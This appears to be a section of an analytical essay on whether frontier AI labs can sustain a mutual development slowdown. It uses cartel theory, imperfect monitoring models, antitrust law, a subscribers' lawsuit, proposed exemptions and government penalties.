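A second measure is a wait before a lab uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own voluntary wait, which it has begun as an experiment, is only 14 days. The two figures allow a rare comparison between what a lab will do alone and what it would like every lab to do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless.

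Häggström supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waits of 14 days per generation would total 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. This is a rough estimate, since labs could use the waiting time for other work and the generations may get shorter. But it suggests that most of the delay Amodei wants would have to come from a rule that also binds his rivals.

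Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with a proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. All of these are proposals for what everyone should do. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to the Axios article.

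### Do benefit-valuing labs hold back poorly?

According to the theory, labs that value AI's benefits gain less from a mutual slowdown and need more patience to sustain it. The record seems to fit this prediction but doesn't test it. Anthropic talks more than most companies about curing disease, and it dropped its promise to pause alone. But a lab that cared only about profit would have done the same, because holding back alone puts a lab at a disadvantage whatever it values. To test the prediction, we would need to see labs with different values enter similar agreements and compare how long those agreements lasted.

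Leaders' statements about benefits are also poor evidence of what their companies value. The carmakers that limited emissions cleaning advertised their environmental efforts too. Taken at face value, Amodei's words count against the simplest version of the prediction, since he is among the most enthusiastic about the benefits and the most insistent on slowing down. His position makes sense if he expects a catastrophe to destroy the benefits, or if his net weight φ is negative despite his hopes for medicine.

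Commercial pressure explains much of the record, even if the laboratories have no concern for users. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in September and was preparing to sell shares, with a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Likewise, in the retail model with constant costs, the larger seller was the more reliable partner. Anthropic's interest in an agreement could therefore reflect its market share as much as its values.

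The share offerings could encourage laboratories to speed up or to slow down. Investors want growth, which is a reason to train the next model quickly. But they may also pay more for a company that seems both powerful and responsible. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists, as one possible reading of Amodei's essay, that it was a marketing ploy before the offering.

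Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later, when it already had the money. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put off going public this year while it continued its safety work. Neither fact fits the marketing explanation very well. A listing may matter more later, because if φ is low enough, an agreement lowers profits, and new shareholders who care only about returns would want to end it.

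Fear of China gives labs another reason not to slow down. An agreement between American labs achieves little if Chinese labs then overtake them, just as a cartel achieves little if outsiders replace the output it withdraws. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". How much this fear should count depends on the size of the American lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers the lead large enough to manage the problem.

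Labs also can't yet check on one another. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he's right, it would be hard to tell whether a lab had kept to an agreed pace, and a lab might refuse to slow down even if a slowdown was what it wanted most.

These explanations predict much the same behavior until someone offers a pause that would bind every lab and that every lab could verify. In Part 2, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. In a review, thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he would, the obstacle is distrust of rivals, which better monitoring could remove. Otherwise, his hopes for AI and his confidence in its safety limit how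 long he is willing to wait, regardless of monitoring.

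## Can monitoring, law or government make a mutual slowdown hold?

Better monitoring would make a mutual slowdown easier to maintain, but US laboratories that agreed on how fast to develop AI would risk breaking antitrust law. A government could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the slowdown itself, and a large enough penalty would make laboratories comply whether or not they trusted one another. At the end of November 2026, the United States had no such rule.

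### When rivals cannot see each other cheat

The grim trigger assumes that each firm can see what the other produced. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that see only the market price. When it falls, they can't tell whether a rival has overproduced or demand is weak. They can still hold output down if, whenever the price drops below a certain level, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restraint.

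No firm cheats in this model, but price wars keep breaking out because demand sometimes falls. The firms have to respond to these false alarms, because otherwise each could cheat and blame weak demand.

Suppose two profit-maximizing firms have a discount factor of 0.95 in the market with price 1 − Q and no costs. An alarm may go off at the end of each period, and if it does, both firms compete for a while. The last column gives the share of periods they spend competing even though neither cheats.

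| Chance of an alarm if a firm cheats | Chance of an alarm if nobody cheats | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Periods spent competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 2 periods | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 3 periods | 23% |
| 40% | 10% | 8 periods | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | None | 100% |

In the last row, restraint fails however long the punishment lasts and however patient the firms are. Restraint requires cheating to be more than 1/(1 − δ*) times as likely as compliance to set off the alarm, where δ* is the minimum discount factor that sustains restraint when firms see everything. For the firms in the table, that is 2.1 times. Under price competition, it is 2 times for profit-maximizers but 9.3 times for firms with θ = 0.4. Labs that value AI's benefits may therefore need much more reliable evidence of cheating than labs that care only about profit.

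False alarms would also harm AI labs more than they harm a cartel, because labs can't unlearn what they discover in a few months of racing.

### Auditors for cartels and evaluators for labs

Some cartels have hired outsiders to reduce this uncertainty. Makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics and rubber, colluded from 1971 to 1999 with the help of a Zurich consultancy, AC-Treuhand. It collected the members' sales figures, worked out who had strayed from the agreed market shares, and kept incriminating papers in its safe. The European Commission fined the consultancy a symbolic €1,000 in 2003, and €348,000 in 2009 for similar services to other cartels.

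The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could do a similar job for a slowdown. As Holland & Knight describe the plan, outside organizations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get lasting, employee-like access to a lab's systems and training processes. They would check that the lab follows its safety rules, report incidents in real time and assess how its models behave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom US regulators station inside large banks.

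People with that much access should notice a large training run, and they could probably find out whether staff were already using an unreleased model for research. Other kinds of progress are harder to see. An idea for training models with half the computing power leaves little trace until someone tries it. A lab could also run experiments through a contractor. And evaluators at Anthropic cannot see what a company without evaluators is doing.

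The plan also doesn't specify who would receive the evaluators' findings. Their main job would be to check each lab against its own safety rules, but a mutual slowdown needs someone to check all the labs against a common limit and tell the others if one exceeds it. Sharing detailed figures would reveal trade secrets and look uncomfortably like AC-Treuhand's work. An evaluator could instead report only whether a lab had stayed within the limit.

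What a lab gains by cheating depends heavily on how fast that report arrives. Suppose again that the race has a 5 percent chance of ending each month. The figures show the overall gain or loss for a profit-maximizing lab that cheats until its rival finds out.

| Months until the rival finds out | Cheating gives no lasting lead | Each month of cheating adds about a 1% chance of a lasting lead |
|---|---|---|
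| 1 | −9.9% | −8.9% |
| 3 | −7.7% | −4.9% |
| 6 | −4.9% | −0.1% |
| 12 | −0.3% | +6.6% |

With the risk of a lasting lead, the rival has to detect cheating within six months to deter it, down from about 12. A lab with a net weight of φ = −0.5, which worries more about harm, would not cheat if its rival would find out within seven months. A lab with θ = 0.4 would cheat unless its rival found out within one month. Monthly reports would therefore be enough to deter all three kinds of lab, but quarterly reports would not deter the lab with θ = 0.4.

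### Why an agreement on pace may be illegal

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts treat price fixing, market sharing and bare limits on output between competitors as illegal, whatever their effect. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts usually apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, in which case a safety argument would be unlikely to succeed.

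The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Joint safety research carries much less legal risk than an agreement to slow development. Holland & Knight distinguish a promise among labs to slow down from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight consider that protection only partial for pacing agreements.

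A lab can legally slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow. Two labs could also legally move at the same cautious pace, as long as they hadn't agreed to. But they would have trouble settling on a pace, or on what counts as violating it, without talking, and antitrust law makes such talks dangerous.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent all paid subscribers to these services in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

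The plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's call, but trace its beginnings to the July statement by AI company employees. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, asking for regulation or requesting an antitrust exemption. They argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their argument is close to the reasoning in the engineers' case.

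An agreement may be hard to prove, because the executives endorsed an idea in public, in different words, and Anthropic and Google announced new models within weeks. Still, a case like this can discourage cooperation long before it is decided, since a company's lawyers may advise its executives to stop discussing the pace of development with rivals.

SpaceXAI has since tried to leave the case and take its dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026). Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) reports that by 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies had an agreement or whether it harmed anyone.

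### Asking for an exemption

Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI wanted Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown would break the law, though Altman added that labs needn't wait for an exemption to begin safety work. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

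Two senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, had already drafted one. Their amendment to the annual defense bill, printed on 13 July in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), would let companies share information about serious AI risks and coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI. The risks it covers include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to either.

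Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Attorney General in advance, describing the risk and the proposed limits, but they wouldn't need approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for security, and that no more than an insubstantial part of their cooperation served another purpose.

That test could be hard to pass. Amodei has argued that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work without losing commercial advantage, and a plaintiff could cite this as a second purpose. The universities in the 568 Presidents Group also had a statutory exemption, but former students still sued them over whether they had met its conditions.

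The text is loose on price fixing and market sharing. The clause saying that the exemption doesn't permit them refers only to the part on sharing information about risks. For joint delays, only the requirement of an exclusive security purpose would guard against price fixing or market sharing.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Even if Congress passed it, the exemption would only permit an agreement. The Attorney General would receive a notice but gain no power to punish a lab that broke the agreement, so the labs would still need to deter one another from breaking it.

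Opposition to an antitrust exemption has come from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former enforcers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading labs from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*.

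Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. He mentioned a 2014 cybersecurity policy as a possible model. That policy lets companies exchange technical warnings about hackers with little antitrust risk. But it was written for threat data, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

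Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. These letters are quicker than legislation and easier to withdraw, but they don't bind private plaintiffs, so a favorable letter would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

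### What environmental agreements suggest

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors address a similar question about environmental agreements. They allow some agreements that restrict competition if these bring benefits the firms couldn't achieve otherwise and consumers receive a fair share of those benefits. The Commission can count cleaner air as a benefit to consumers, for example, if the people who breathe it are largely the same people who buy the product.

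A slowdown might do better under this approach than under US law, since almost everyone who uses AI would also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. But the labs would need evidence of how much the slowdown reduced that risk, and would have to show that no milder restriction would be enough. Competitors can also agree to do less for the environment, as the carmakers did when they limited emissions cleaning.

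Whether cooperation helps depends on what the firms coordinate. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?*, modeled firms that first invest in sustainability, which their customers value, and then choose outputs or prices. When the firms coordinate their investments, they invest less, because each no longer tries to win customers with a greener product. When they coordinate outputs or prices instead, each customer they attract brings in a higher profit, so they invest more, and consumers may even gain.

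For AI, this would mean that labs should coordinate their pace and compete on safety, nearly the reverse of what US law encourages. The comparison is imperfect, though, because customers can see that a model is reliable and pay extra for it, but no lab can charge them for a lower risk of catastrophe that benefits everyone else too.

A standard model of shared research, from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), shows how much this matters. In the model, each firm's research also helps its rival. Suppose a lab's safety effort x costs it x² and raises the value to users of its own model by x and of its rival's by βx. The labs then compete in the market with price 1 − Q.

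| Share of the benefit that reaches the rival (β) | Effort if labs decide separately | Effort if labs decide jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

An agreement cuts safety effort by more than half if the work helps only the lab that does it, but nearly triples effort if the work helps both labs equally. Labs should therefore share the cost of research that any of them can use, such as methods for detecting deception in models, and keep competing on how reliable their products are. Shared research wouldn't slow any lab down, but if it made models safer sooner, the labs would need a shorter slowdown.

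### Penalties from outside

A binding rule changes the calculation because rivals no longer have to do the punishing. Suppose a regulator detects cheating with probability b and imposes a penalty F. A firm complies if the expected penalty is at least as large as the temptation:

bF ≥ W^D − W^C.

Whether the rule works no longer depends on the discount factor, so it can work for impatient firms and even in a last period that everyone can foresee. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty worth a quarter of one period's profit is enough to keep a profit-maximizer in the Cournot market at an output of 1/4.

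A regulator can also fine a lab without making the others speed up, whereas a lab that fears a race may not dare to restart it to punish a rival.

The penalty needed still depends on the labs' values. To keep a firm with θ = 0.4 to the same output, the penalty would have to be about four times as large, because that firm also wants buyers to have more. A fine may also come too late if a lab has already gained a lasting lead. The regulator would then need the power to stop the lab from training or using the model.

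Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October, would create part of such a system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, independent evaluators would examine each lab periodically. They would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who could halt the model's release.

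The bill would not limit how fast labs develop models. A lab could still use a blocked model internally to build the next one, unless the judge's powers extended beyond releases. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to have become policy language. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who considers a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, stronger but called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable".

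### What governments have put in place

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The auditors might one day help verify a slowdown. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI down.

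State laws are binding but do not limit the pace of AI development. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. These reports could help labs learn of each other's accidents, but labs don't have to report that they are training a model faster than their rivals expect.

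The fines are also small for a company the size of Anthropic. California can charge up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules, and Cimino has promised to narrow that part.

No state or federal law can bind Chinese laboratories. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it relies on what each government chooses to disclose, and neither can use it to inspect the other's data centers.

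The two countries also have no court above them that could impose a penalty. If they ever agreed on a common pace, each would have to detect the other's cheating and be willing to respond, and whether the agreement held would again depend on δ*.
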